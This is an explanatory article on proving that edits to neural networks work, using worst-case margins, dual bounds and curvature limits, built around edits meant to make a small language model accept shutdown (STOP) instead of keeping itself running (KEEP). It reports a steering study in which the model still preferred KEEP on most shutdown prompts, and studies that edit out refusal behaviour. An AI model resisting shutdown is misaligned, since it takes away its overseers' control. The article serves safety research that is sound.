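# Certifying Model Edits with Worst-Case Bounds, and What a Failed Check Shows

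## What does it mean to certify a model edit?

A model edit is a deliberate change to a neural network after training. Engineers edit models to remove or alter a behaviour without retraining, and they normally judge the result by running the edited model on test prompts. Certifying an edit means proving mathematically that it has its intended effect in every case in a stated set, including those nobody has tested. The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Researchers have held an annual competition for neural network verifiers since 2020, but that work mostly concerns a fixed network under changing inputs, and proofs about edits are newer and less common.

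Suppose a language model reads a description of a pending shutdown and must answer either STOP, which accepts the shutdown, or KEEP, which leaves the process running. The unedited model answers KEEP on some of these prompts, and the edit should make it answer STOP. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tests such an edit to a small open model on listed scenarios, without attempting a proof.

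The model's preference comes down to two numbers. For each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next, the network computes a score, the logit. A formula named softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between two logits:

P(KEEP) / P(STOP) = exp( z(KEEP) − z(STOP) )

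The margin is the score of the unwanted answer minus the score of the wanted one. If the unwanted answer, KEEP, has a logit of 3.1 and the wanted answer, STOP, has a logit of 2.4, the margin is 0.7 and KEEP is about twice as probable as STOP. If an edit changes the logits to 2.5 and 2.9, the margin becomes −0.4 and STOP becomes more probable. A margin of zero or below counts as safe. The order of the options can also affect a model's answer, so each multiple-choice prompt has one margin for the ordering AB and another for BA, and the edit has to bring both down.

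### Kinds of edit

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, define three kinds of edit on a network with a single hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ ρ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants (biases), and ρ replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of W₁ holds the weights into one hidden neuron. Ablation sets a neuron's row of W₁ and its entry in b₁ to zero, so the neuron outputs zero on every input. A weight edit zeroes only one entry of W₂, so one output stops receiving a neuron's signal while the other outputs still get it. Steering adds a vector to b₁, which shifts each hidden neuron's input by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt.

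One of these kinds of edit can become another. Suppose steering pushes one neuron down by an amount s. The neuron still fires when its input exceeds s. But if s exceeds the highest value that input can reach, the neuron never fires, so the steered network and the ablated network are the same function, and any proof about one also holds for the other.

In large language models, steering usually means adding a vector to the activations, the intermediate values between prompt and answer, while the model runs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) therefore classes steering as transient, whereas knowledge editing changes the stored parameters. This difference matters little for a proof, which concerns the function the network computes. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write these interventions as one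 expression. A layer that used to output Wh + b now outputs (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb), where h is the layer's input and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the edit. Steering changes only b.

Some steering can be built into the weight matrices. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) take a unit vector d that corresponds to a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and replace W with W − ddᵀW. The new matrix's output has no component along d, and the model needs no extra step at run time. The symbol Δ can stand for any of these edits.

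### Removal and preservation

A safety certificate needs two claims about the same edited model. The removal claim is that the target behaviour is gone on one set of inputs, meaning that the margin after the edit is at most zero for every shutdown prompt in the set. The preservation claim is that other behaviour survives on another set. For example, the model should still add correctly and keep a backup running when a user asks for that. Uddin and colleagues also require the unedited model to show the target behaviour throughout the removal set, since otherwise an edit could be certified as removing behaviour that was never there.

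A certificate must prove both removal and preservation, because a useless edit can satisfy either one alone. Adding 1,000 to the STOP logit on every input makes removal easy to prove, because the model then ranks STOP above KEEP everywhere, including on the request about the backup. Setting the whole output layer to zero also works, because every logit and every margin is then zero, which counts as safe. Preservation is even easier to prove, because the edit Δ = 0 leaves the model unchanged, including the behavior the edit was meant to remove.

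Practical edits show a milder form of this conflict. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight edits, low-rank updates and steering vectors on two mid-sized language models. They separately scored how much the answers leaned towards a target concept and their utility, meaning whether they were coherent and did the task. The lean grew roughly in proportion to the strength at first and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and fell as the edit got stronger. An edit strong enough to make removal easy to prove may well be too strong for preservation.

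Some methods guarantee success on the inputs that need repair but not on other inputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for example, only measures "drawdown", the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one optimisation problem to look for a small weight change that gives the right label a minimum lead on a repair set and keeps a minimum lead on a "remain set" of inputs that the model already handles.

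Uddin and colleagues take preserving a skill to mean that the edited model still uses it wherever it should and does not use it where it should not. They consider this claim more useful than a bound on how far the model's outputs move, which an earlier method, BlockCert, attaches to weight edits. The target skill can survive a large movement, and a small movement can still damage other behaviour. If a model favours the correct sum by a logit difference of only 0.05, a shift of 0.1 can make it choose a wrong answer.

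### Tests, statistical guarantees and proofs

These three sorts of evidence differ in the cases they cover. A test covers only the cases that were run. If the edited model prefers STOP on 100 shutdown prompts in both orderings, the test is as good as a proof for those 200 cases, but it doesn't establish what the model prefers on any other prompt.

A statistical guarantee limits how often failures occur under a given distribution, but it does not rule them out. Uddin and colleagues sampled two million random inputs to small edited networks and found none on which the removed skill survived. A Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion, puts the share of inputs on which the skill survives below 1.5 in a million, with 95% confidence. But a solver (a program that decides whether a set of mathematical constraints has a solution) had already found such inputs for the same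 networks. Both results are correct, since the share can be tiny without being zero. The bound also assumes that inputs are sampled uniformly, and someone searching for a jailbreak does not sample that way.

A deterministic proof covers every member of a set, which may be infinite. Write R for the set and m(x) for the margin after the edit. The claim is then:

for all x in R, m(x) ≤ 0

One way to prove the claim is to look for a counterexample, an x in R with m(x) > 0, and show that none exists. Another is to compute a worst-case bound, a number U such that m(x) ≤ U for every x in R. If U ≤ 0, the claim follows. Neither method uses a confidence level or an assumption about how often each input occurs.

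### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verifier, the program that looks for such a proof, can prove the claim, refute it with a counterexample, or leave it undecided. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example of a refutation. The network is f(x) = x, and the claim is that the output is at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 meets the condition but gives an output of 0.99, so the claim is false. In the STOP/KEEP case, a counterexample would be one prompt from the set, in one ordering, on which the edited model still scores KEEP above STOP.

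The third verdict can occur even when the claim is true. Suppose the margin is m(x) = x − x − 0.1, for x between 0 and 1. It equals −0.1 everywhere, so the claim m(x) ≤ 0 is true. A method that saves compute by bounding each term separately allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0, which gives an upper bound of 0.9. It can't prove the claim, and no counterexample exists. The same problem can arise in real networks because one input reaches the output along many paths. *FAME* (2026) describes this as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the bounds are too loose to show it.

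A case can also be left undecided because the verifier runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a run in which a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness claims about image classifiers. It timed out on 2,994, about 5%.

A sound verifier never certifies a false claim. Definitions of a complete verifier vary. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true claim. They point out that a search for counterexamples meets this definition if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter and more useful definition, under which a complete verifier must produce a proof or a counterexample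 for any network in finite time. Soundness can also be met trivially, by a program that always returns "undecided". Safety certificates should still require soundness, because an unsound method can issue false certificates, while an incomplete one only misses some valid ones.

A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the model on it and look at the output. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 relied on this when tools disagreed. A tool that reported a violation had to supply the input, which the organisers replayed on a fixed software set-up. A tool that reported a proof did not have to supply comparable evidence, though Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. The organisers awarded 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided case, and deducted 150 for a wrong result.

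A method that is sound on paper can still give wrong results if the program that implements it has bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples and found bugs in the well-known tools α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026, where it settled 3,164 instances in the main track and had one result marked incorrect. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 results marked incorrect, though that count includes violations reported without a counterexample.

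### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate applies to a specific model, edit, set of cases and property. If any of these changes, the old proof no longer applies, even if the claim is still true. The exception is a change that only weakens the claim. For example, a proof for a set of prompts also covers every subset of it, and a proof that the margin stays below −0.1 also proves that it stays below zero.

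The model is the part most likely to change after release. Glass and colleagues removed refusal from five language models with a weight edit and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, while their reinforcement-learning set-up undid 2%. Yet fine-tuning restored only about 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights. Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore does not show that the behaviour is unchanged, and they recommend repeating the validation after any further training.

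The model being certified also includes the arithmetic it runs on. Computers round numbers, and the result depends on precision and on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. A proof about exact real numbers may therefore not hold for the program that runs. For their smallest network, Uddin and colleagues address this by proving their claims with a margin of 10⁻⁹, which is much larger than the rounding error of about 10⁻¹³.

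A certificate for an edit at one strength is no evidence about the next, because a stronger edit can restore a skill that a weaker one removed. Uddin and colleagues construct a small network where this happens. The skill's output is 1 before the edit, so the skill is present. Steering at strength 1 lowers the output to −1, and removal holds. At strength 2 the output returns to 1, because the stronger push also silences a neuron that was suppressing the skill. From strength 2.5 upwards, removal holds again.

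The set of cases fails more obviously when someone words a shutdown prompt in a way the set does not include.

Small changes in how the property is worded can reverse the verdict. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the stated constraints only to within a small tolerance. Loosening a constraint changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original claim while another refuted the loosened one, and both would be counted as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the constraints exactly. The STOP/KEEP margin also leaves a gap, because it compares only those two tokens. If a third token outscores both, the model gives neither answer, but a certificate that the margin is at most zero is still valid.

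## How is one bound computed over many prompts and answer orderings?

An edit that has to work on many prompts, each in several orderings, comes with a long list of margins. Removal depends only on the largest of them. Write m(i, o, Δ) for the margin on prompt i in answer ordering o after the edit Δ. The worst-case margin is

M(Δ) = max over i and o of m(i, o, Δ)

and the removal claim holds on the whole list exactly when M(Δ) ≤ 0. Suppose an edit leaves one shutdown prompt with margins of −1.2 in ordering AB and −0.3 in BA, and another prompt with −2.0 in AB and 0.1 in BA. The average is −0.85, which looks comfortable. The worst-case margin is 0.1, because in one of the four cases the model still answers KEEP.

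Research on steering mostly works with averages. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) plots the mean logit difference over the test prompts against steering strength and measures success by the slope of the best-fitting line. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares seven ways of writing the training prompts and reports that all the resulting vectors have a positive effect on average. Davaripour cites the same paper as showing that steering pushed the answer the wrong way on some prompts. A worst-case margin reveals such prompts even when the mean hides them.

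### How much the ordering matters

One ordering per prompt is not enough, because a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tend to favour particular option letters whatever the options contain, and studies from 2026 find that newer models still change their answers when the options are reordered.

Answer order has a large effect in small models. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) read the answers of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B from the logits of the letters A to D. They showed each of 1,200 questions in eight of its 24 possible orderings. The smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions and the larger one on 55%. Because this method involves no random sampling, the changes come from the ordering. Both models are close in size to the 0.8-billion-parameter model in Davaripour's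 shutdown study.

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 exam questions. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5-7B on 31% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. Telling the Llama model to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points but left the share of changed answers about the same, so better accuracy doesn't show that the ordering has stopped mattering.

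The evidence for large models is more reassuring. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put every correct answer in a test under the same letter and measured how accuracy changed with the choice of letter. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. They conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias.

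That conclusion rests on average accuracy, which can stay nearly the same while individual answers change in both directions. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the options on 1,700 questions. GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched between wrong answers on another 52, so 170 answers changed but the number correct rose by only six. Scores designed to measure bias can also miss these changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that a common score equals the share of answers that flip multiplied by how unevenly the flipped answers are spread over the positions, so the score is zero if they are spread evenly, however many flip.

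Models that generate text vary from run to run, so order explains only part of the instability. Song and colleagues checked this by asking each question eight times in its original order. For six language models, reordering raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over repetition alone. By contrast, twelve models that output probabilities directly over the supplied options gave the same answer every time on at least 91.9% of the questions when the order stayed fixed, but lost between 23.2% and 64.2% of their initially correct answers when the order changed. A certificate for an edit concerns a margin computed directly from the network's scores, so these twelve models are probably the better guide to the variation it must cover.

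In the STOP/KEEP prompts, KEEP is labelled A in one ordering and B in the other. An edit that only makes the model favour the letter B lowers the margin in the first ordering and raises it by the same amount in the second. Such an edit can look successful in one ordering when it has only moved the failure to the other.

### Running every case

For one given edit and a finite list of prompts, running every case gives M(Δ) directly, without a bound. A question with k options has k! orderings (k factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k), which is 2 for two options, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten. A list of 1,000 four-option questions therefore takes 24,000 runs, which is feasible. But some of the legal questions that Song and colleagues used have 32 options and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, which is too many to run.

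Evaluators often save computation with cyclic permutation, which rotates the options so that each one appears in every position once. For k options, this multiplies the computation by k instead of k!, as *GYROval* (2026) notes. With two options, the rotations AB and BA are the only orderings. With four options, the rotations cover only 4 of the 24 orderings, and results can differ on the other 20. Khan and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the four rotations of the original order, and separately over the four rotations of the reversed order. The two averaged answers still disagreed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. A worst-case margin computed over rotations therefore holds only for those rotations.

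Enumeration also fails when the claim covers inputs nobody has listed. Random sampling missed the surviving skill in the networks Uddin and colleagues tested, and a fine grid can miss it too. In a two-input network they built, the skill is absent at all 40,401 grid points but survives in a band 0.0006 wide between points 0.002 apart. They also prove that no finite number of deterministic tests can certify removal over a continuous region if the tester sees only inputs and outputs, even if the tester uses earlier results to choose each new test. A proof for such a region has to use the network's internals, for example to compute a bound that holds across the whole region.

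Enumeration also fails for claims about many edits, which arise whenever an engineer has no particular edit in mind.

### Checking one edit, or asking whether any edit would do

The term "screen" is used for two different checks. A single-edit check computes M(Δ), or an upper bound on it, for a finished edit Δ. A feasibility screen tests whether any edit within a norm cap, ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ, would bring every margin down to zero. Here ‖Δ‖ measures the size of the edit. With the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared components.

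The feasibility screen can show, before anyone searches for an edit, that no edit within the size cap can succeed. This helps an engineer who wants a small edit because large ones tend to damage other behaviour. Trying candidates can't rule them all out, because there are infinitely many edits within the cap.

The problem becomes manageable after linearisation. Number the cases j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each case is one prompt in one ordering. Let m_j be the unedited model's margin in case j, and let g_j be the gradient, which lists how fast that margin changes as each component of the edit grows. The predicted margin after the edit is then

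m_j + g_j · Δ

where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. A real network's margin departs from this straight line, so any conclusion about the linear model carries over to the network only with a bound on the error. Within the linear model, the best achievable worst-case margin is

V(ρ) = min over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of max over j of ( m_j + g_j · Δ )

If V(ρ) is zero or negative, some edit within the cap makes every predicted margin safe. The engineer can then check that one edit on the real model. If V(ρ) is positive, no edit within the cap does this in the linear model.

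### Proving that no edit works

The proof that no good edit exists comes from a second optimisation problem, the dual, because an optimiser can fail to find a good edit even when there is one. The dual has one unknown per case instead of one per component of the edit, and deriving it takes three steps.

Give each case a weight λ_j. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, so they define a weighted average, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. For every edit Δ, therefore,

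max over j of ( m_j + g_j · Δ ) ≥ Σ λ_j m_j + ( Σ λ_j g_j ) · Δ

The right-hand side contains only one combined gradient, G = Σ λ_j g_j. The edit that lowers G · Δ most points exactly against G and uses the whole cap, which gives −ρ‖G‖. Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization*, state this identity for an arbitrary norm, and *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof. Putting it into the inequality gives

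V(ρ) ≥ Σ λ_j m_j − ρ ‖ Σ λ_j g_j ‖

This holds for any valid choice of weights, so if the right-hand side is positive for even one choice, no edit within the cap works in the linear model.

The dual problem is to find the weights that make the right-hand side as large as possible. At the best weights the two sides are equal, so whenever the linear model has no solution, some set of weights proves it. The equality follows from the minimax theorem, since the edits within the cap and the permitted weights both form closed, bounded, convex sets and the expression is linear in each. *A Scalable Min-Max Multi-Gradient Descent Method for Multi-Objective Transportation Problems* (2025) works through a similar problem, with a penalty on the squared size of the step instead of the cap and no starting margins. Its dual variables are also nonnegative weights that sum to one. The idea is older than its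 use in multi-task training. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) uses it to relate the widest gap a linear classifier can leave between two classes to the smallest weighted combination of the data points.

If the cap uses a norm other than the Euclidean one, the bound measures G with the dual of that norm, which is the largest value of G · v over all v of size one in the cap's norm. Chayti and colleagues list the common pairs. A cap on the largest absolute component of Δ pairs with the sum of the absolute components of G. When Δ is a change to a weight matrix, a cap on its spectral norm (the most the matrix can stretch any vector) pairs with the nuclear norm of G, which is the sum of G's singular values.

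Anyone who trusts the margins and gradients can check such a proof by computing a weighted sum and a norm. The search for weights can be approximate, because poor weights give a weaker but still valid bound. With the Euclidean norm, the search can use the dot products g_i · g_j for each pair of cases in place of the gradients. For 200 cases, the search has 200 unknowns even if the edit has a billion components, although computing the gradients takes a backward pass through the network for each case.

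### An example with two orderings

Take one shutdown prompt in two orderings, and an edit with two components, x and y. In ordering AB the margin is 1 and the gradient is (2, 0). In BA the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, 1). The predicted margins after the edit are

AB: 1 + 2x

BA: 0.5 − x + y

Lowering x helps AB and hurts BA. Lowering y helps BA and leaves AB alone.

For a single ordering, the smallest edit that brings a margin m with gradient g to zero is −m g / ‖g‖². *FishBack* (2026) derives a more elaborate version for steering language models, which moves one linearised concept by a set amount while disturbing the model's predictions as little as possible. Such formulas always give an answer for one constraint with a nonzero gradient. In the example, though, the smallest edit for each ordering alone raises the other's margin. The edit for AB is (−0.5, 0), which doubles the BA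 margin to 1, and the edit for BA is (0.25, −0.25), which raises the AB margin to 1.5.

Fixing the AB ordering requires x ≤ −0.5, and fixing BA requires y ≤ x − 0.5. The point closest to zero that meets both conditions is (−0.5, −1). Its norm is √(0.25 + 1) = 1.118, so no edit fixes both orderings under a cap of 1.

| Edit (x, y) | Norm | AB margin | BA margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
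| Smallest for AB alone: (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest for BA alone: (0.25, −0.25) | 0.354 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Smallest for the average: (−0.75, −0.75) | 1.061 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest for both: (−0.5, −1) | 1.118 | 0 | 0 |
| Best with a cap of 1: (−0.462, −0.887) | 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The dual proves the failure at a cap of 1 without reference to any picture of the region. Use weights of 3/7 for AB and 4/7 for BA. The weighted margin is 3/7 × 1 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 5/7, or 0.714. The weighted gradient is 3/7 × (2, 0) + 4/7 × (−1, 1) = (2/7, 4/7), and its norm is 0.639. The bound is therefore

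0.714 − 1 × 0.639 = 0.075

so every edit of norm 1 or less leaves at least one ordering with a margin of at least 0.075. The best possible result is about 0.0755, so these weights are very nearly optimal. They come from the edit that fixes both orderings, since (−0.5, −1) equals minus the sum of 0.75 times the AB gradient and 1 times the BA gradient. Dividing 0.75 and 1 by their total of 1.75 gives 3/7 and 4/7. The same weights rule out every cap below 1.118, because the bound stays positive until ρ reaches 0.714 / 0.639.

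Someone who didn't know the best weights could find good ones by trial. Chayti and colleagues train on several tasks at once with a rule that gives more weight to any task the current step is harming, and a similar rule works here. Starting from equal weights, the edit of norm 1 that lowers the average fastest is (−0.707, −0.707). It leaves AB with a margin of −0.41 and BA with a margin of 0.5, so BA should get more weight. Multiplying each weight by e^(0.3 × its margin) and rescaling the weights to sum to one gives about 0.43 for AB and 0.57 for BA, which is already close to the best choice.

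The average is a poor substitute for the maximum even in this small problem. The two margins average 0.75 and the gradients average (0.5, 0.5), so the smallest edit that brings the average margin to zero is (−0.75, −0.75). It lowers AB to −0.5, which is more than necessary, and leaves BA unchanged at 0.5. A larger edit in the same direction doesn't help, because the BA margin doesn't change when x and y fall by the same amount. With a cap of 1.1, a screen on the average margin would pass, but the weights 3/7 and 4/7 still give a positive bound of about 0.01, which proves that no edit within the cap fixes both orderings.

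### Adding preservation to the same problem

The linear problem can also include behaviour that an edit must preserve. Suppose a user asks the model to keep a backup running, so KEEP is now the wanted answer. The margin, STOP minus KEEP, starts at −0.2 and must stay at or below zero. If its gradient is (0, −1), the predicted margin is −0.2 − y. The edit (−0.5, −1), which fixed both shutdown orderings, raises it to 0.8 and so breaks the backup request.

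A larger cap would not help. Give the three cases weights of 0.2 for AB, 0.4 for BA and 0.4 for the backup request. The weighted gradients cancel exactly:

0.2 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 1) + 0.4 × (0, −1) = (0, 0)

The weighted margin is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.32. Since ρ multiplies a norm of zero, the worst-case margin is at least 0.32 for an edit of any size. When the weighted gradients cancel and the weighted margin is positive, no edit can meet all the requirements in the linear model. The weights identify a set of cases that conflict, which tells an engineer more than a long list of failed edits would.

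### What researchers have run on language models

No published study seems to have run the full linear screen, with the dual weights, on a pretrained language model, though several come close in some respects. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates the step from each layer to the next as linear and uses control theory to choose a steering vector for every layer. Like *FishBack*, it uses linearisation to design an edit, but neither method tests whether one edit of limited size could satisfy every prompt and ordering in a list.

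*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) screens given edits by experiment. Raj tried nine steering strengths, including zero, on four models and seven behaviours, among them corrigibility and survival instinct. A strength counted as feasible only if accuracy on each of three benchmarks dropped by no more than a set amount, judged by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This test takes the worst case across benchmarks but averages over the questions within each. Raj then froze the strongest feasible edit and tested it on new questions. With an allowed drop of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero edits still met both the behaviour and accuracy requirements. With three points, 72.7% did.

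Davaripour's September 2026 study is the closest match to the STOP/KEEP problem, because it uses gradients of the KEEP-minus-STOP logit difference and tests both answer orderings. The study used Qwen3.5-0.8B and 24 training scenarios, half about shutting down the model itself and half about shutting down another process. Davaripour computed the gradient with respect to the activation at the tenth block, averaged the gradients over the two orderings and then over the scenarios, and scaled the average to length one. This gives a single direction with 1,024 components. Steering pushes the activation against this direction at one of five strengths, from 1% to 20% of the activation's length.

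The procedure doesn't steer every prompt. A classifier first estimates whether the prompt concerns a shutdown, and if it does and the model prefers KEEP, the procedure tries the five strengths from smallest to largest. It accepts the first one that meets three conditions:

- The preferred answer changes from KEEP to STOP.
- The probability of KEEP falls, beyond a tiny numerical tolerance.
- The two valid answers together keep at least half of the total probability and lose no more than 0.02 of it.

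If no strength qualifies, the rule keeps the unsteered answer. The last condition guards against edits that appear to work only because they make the model produce something other than A or B. Davaripour used the training data to choose this rule from 160 candidates and froze it before the evaluation.

The held-out set had 96 shutdown scenarios and 96 controls, each in both orderings. Davaripour calls one scenario in one ordering a view, so there were 192 shutdown views and 192 control views. The unsteered model preferred KEEP on 116 of the shutdown views, and the classifier marked 84 of those as eligible for steering. The procedure changed 2 of the 84. On the smaller validation set, it changed 2 of 39. All four changes were in the AB view of a scenario where the model already chose STOP in the BA view, so steering made the two orderings agree. No scenario that started with KEEP in both orderings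 changed in either of them.

The answer did not change on any of the 192 held-out control views. This is weaker evidence for preservation than it looks, because the classifier flagged only 8 of the 96 control scenarios, so at most 16 views could have been steered. The results for the other 176 mostly show that the classifier did not flag them.

The study is an empirical check, not a certificate, but steering clearly fails it on the listed shutdown views. After steering, KEEP scores higher on 114 of the 192 held-out views, so the worst-case margin is above zero. The classifier missed 32 of these views, and on the other 82 none of the five steering strengths met the conditions.

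Averaging the gradients over the two orderings may be part of the reason. In the two-ordering example, the averaged direction has no effect on the BA margin at any strength. Nobody has tested whether this also happens in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Davaripour suggests instead that one direction may not capture every form of shutdown behaviour. He also points out that the study lacks a baseline with five attempts, which would separate the benefit of the learned direction from the benefit of repeated attempts.

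The five strengths were tested along one line in a 1,024-dimensional space, so their failure on most views leaves open whether a different edit of the same size would work. A feasibility screen could address that for the training scenarios with little extra computation. Davaripour's method already computes a gradient for each of the 24 scenarios in each ordering, so the dual problem would have only 48 weights. Each gradient would have to be multiplied by the length of its own activation, because the steering strength is a fraction of that length, and the cap on the strength would be 0.2. A positive bound would prove that, in the linear model, no single direction and strength within the cap turns all 48 views to STOP.

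## What do linearisation and a norm cap assume?

A proof from the linear screen holds for the real network only if the remainder, the gap between the true margin and its linear prediction, has a known bound for every edit within the cap.

### How large the remainder can be

Write m(Δ) for the true margin in one case after the edit Δ, and g for its gradient at Δ = 0. Then

m(Δ) = m(0) + g · Δ + r(Δ)

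where r(Δ) is the remainder. Its size depends on how much the gradient changes on the way from the unedited model to the edited one. Suppose that for any two edits u and v within the cap,

‖∇m(u) − ∇m(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

The number L, the smoothness constant, limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere within the cap. Now apply the edit gradually, as tΔ, with t rising from 0 to 1. At each t the gradient differs from g by at most Lt‖Δ‖, so the margin's rate of change differs from the straight-line rate g · Δ by at most Lt‖Δ‖². Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

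|r(Δ)| ≤ (L/2) ‖Δ‖²

Halving the edit therefore halves the linear part but cuts the limit on the remainder to a quarter, which is why linearisation works well for small edits.

The derivation requires L to bound the curvature at every point between 0 and Δ, not just at the starting point. It also requires a gradient without jumps. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, the gradient can jump when a neuron switches on or off, so a finite L exists only if no such switch within the cap affects the margin's gradient.

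L matters for claims about many edits at once, such as the claim that no edit within the cap works, and for certifying an edit using only the unedited model's margins and gradients. An engineer who can run a finished edit on every listed case doesn't need L.

### The two orderings with curvature

In the earlier example, the predicted margins were 1 + 2x for the ordering AB and 0.5 − x + y for BA. The smallest edit that fixed both was (−0.5, −1), with norm 1.118. Now suppose that L is 0.2 for both margins, so the remainder can add up to 0.1‖Δ‖². For this edit ‖Δ‖² is 1.25, so each true margin could be as high as 0.125, and the model might still answer KEEP in both orderings. To certify an edit, both of these must hold:

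1 + 2x + 0.1‖Δ‖² ≤ 0

0.5 − x + y + 0.1‖Δ‖² ≤ 0

The smallest edit that meets both conditions is about (−0.605, −1.314), with norm 1.446.

Curvature could also make a smaller edit sufficient. If the true margins lie 0.1‖Δ‖² below their linear estimates, the edit (−0.453, −0.859), with norm 0.971, brings both to zero. An edit within the cap of 1 would then work on the real model, even though the linear screen failed at that cap.

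| Remainder | Smallest edit (x, y) | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.1‖Δ‖² from both margins | (−0.453, −0.859) | 0.971 |
| Zero, as the linear screen assumes | (−0.5, −1) | 1.118 |
| Can add up to 0.1‖Δ‖² to both margins | (−0.605, −1.314) | 1.446 |

If we know only that L is at most 0.2, we can rule out every edit with a norm below about 0.97 and certify one with a norm of 1.446. For caps between those values, we can't tell from the calculation whether any edit works.

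In this example, the method can't certify an edit of any size if L is somewhat larger, above about 0.284. The remainder can then add more than about 0.142‖Δ‖², which grows with the square of the edit's size, while the linear gain grows only in proportion to it. L can also grow with the cap, because it has to hold over a larger region. An L proved only for edits of norm 1 or less therefore can't be used to certify the edit of norm 1.446.

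### Proving L and estimating it

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) proves limits on the curvature of the difference between two logits as a network's input changes. The same mathematics applies to steering, because adding a vector to a layer's activations changes the input to the rest of the network. The curvature is described by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference. In a two-layer network with smooth activation functions, the input affects this matrix only through the second derivative of each neuron's activation function. That derivative stays between two known numbers, so Singla and Feizi take the worst value for each neuron separately, which gives limits on the eigenvalues that hold for every input. The largest absolute value within those limits can serve as L.

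Singla and Feizi extended the method to deeper networks and tested it on images of handwritten digits. They certified that the answer stays correct within a set distance of the input for 69.8% of images with two-layer networks, 57.8% with three layers and 53.2% with four. They trained these networks with a penalty on the curvature bound. They warn that deep networks trained without the penalty can get large bounds, and that a bound far above the true curvature makes the certificate vacuous. An engineer who edits a pretrained language model usually starts from a network trained without that penalty. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) passes the bound from layer to layer, which makes it easier to scale, but the tests again used small images.

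A correct bound can still be far too large. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) compares two ways to bound the remainder for powers of x. For x⁴ between 0 and 1, the straight-line approximation at 0 is zero, so the remainder is x⁴, which never exceeds x². The usual method takes the largest value of half the second derivative, which is 6, and so bounds the remainder by 6x². The paper's program, AutoBound, tracks the polynomial's coefficients and gets the bound x². *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) also warns that evaluating the derivative with interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds.

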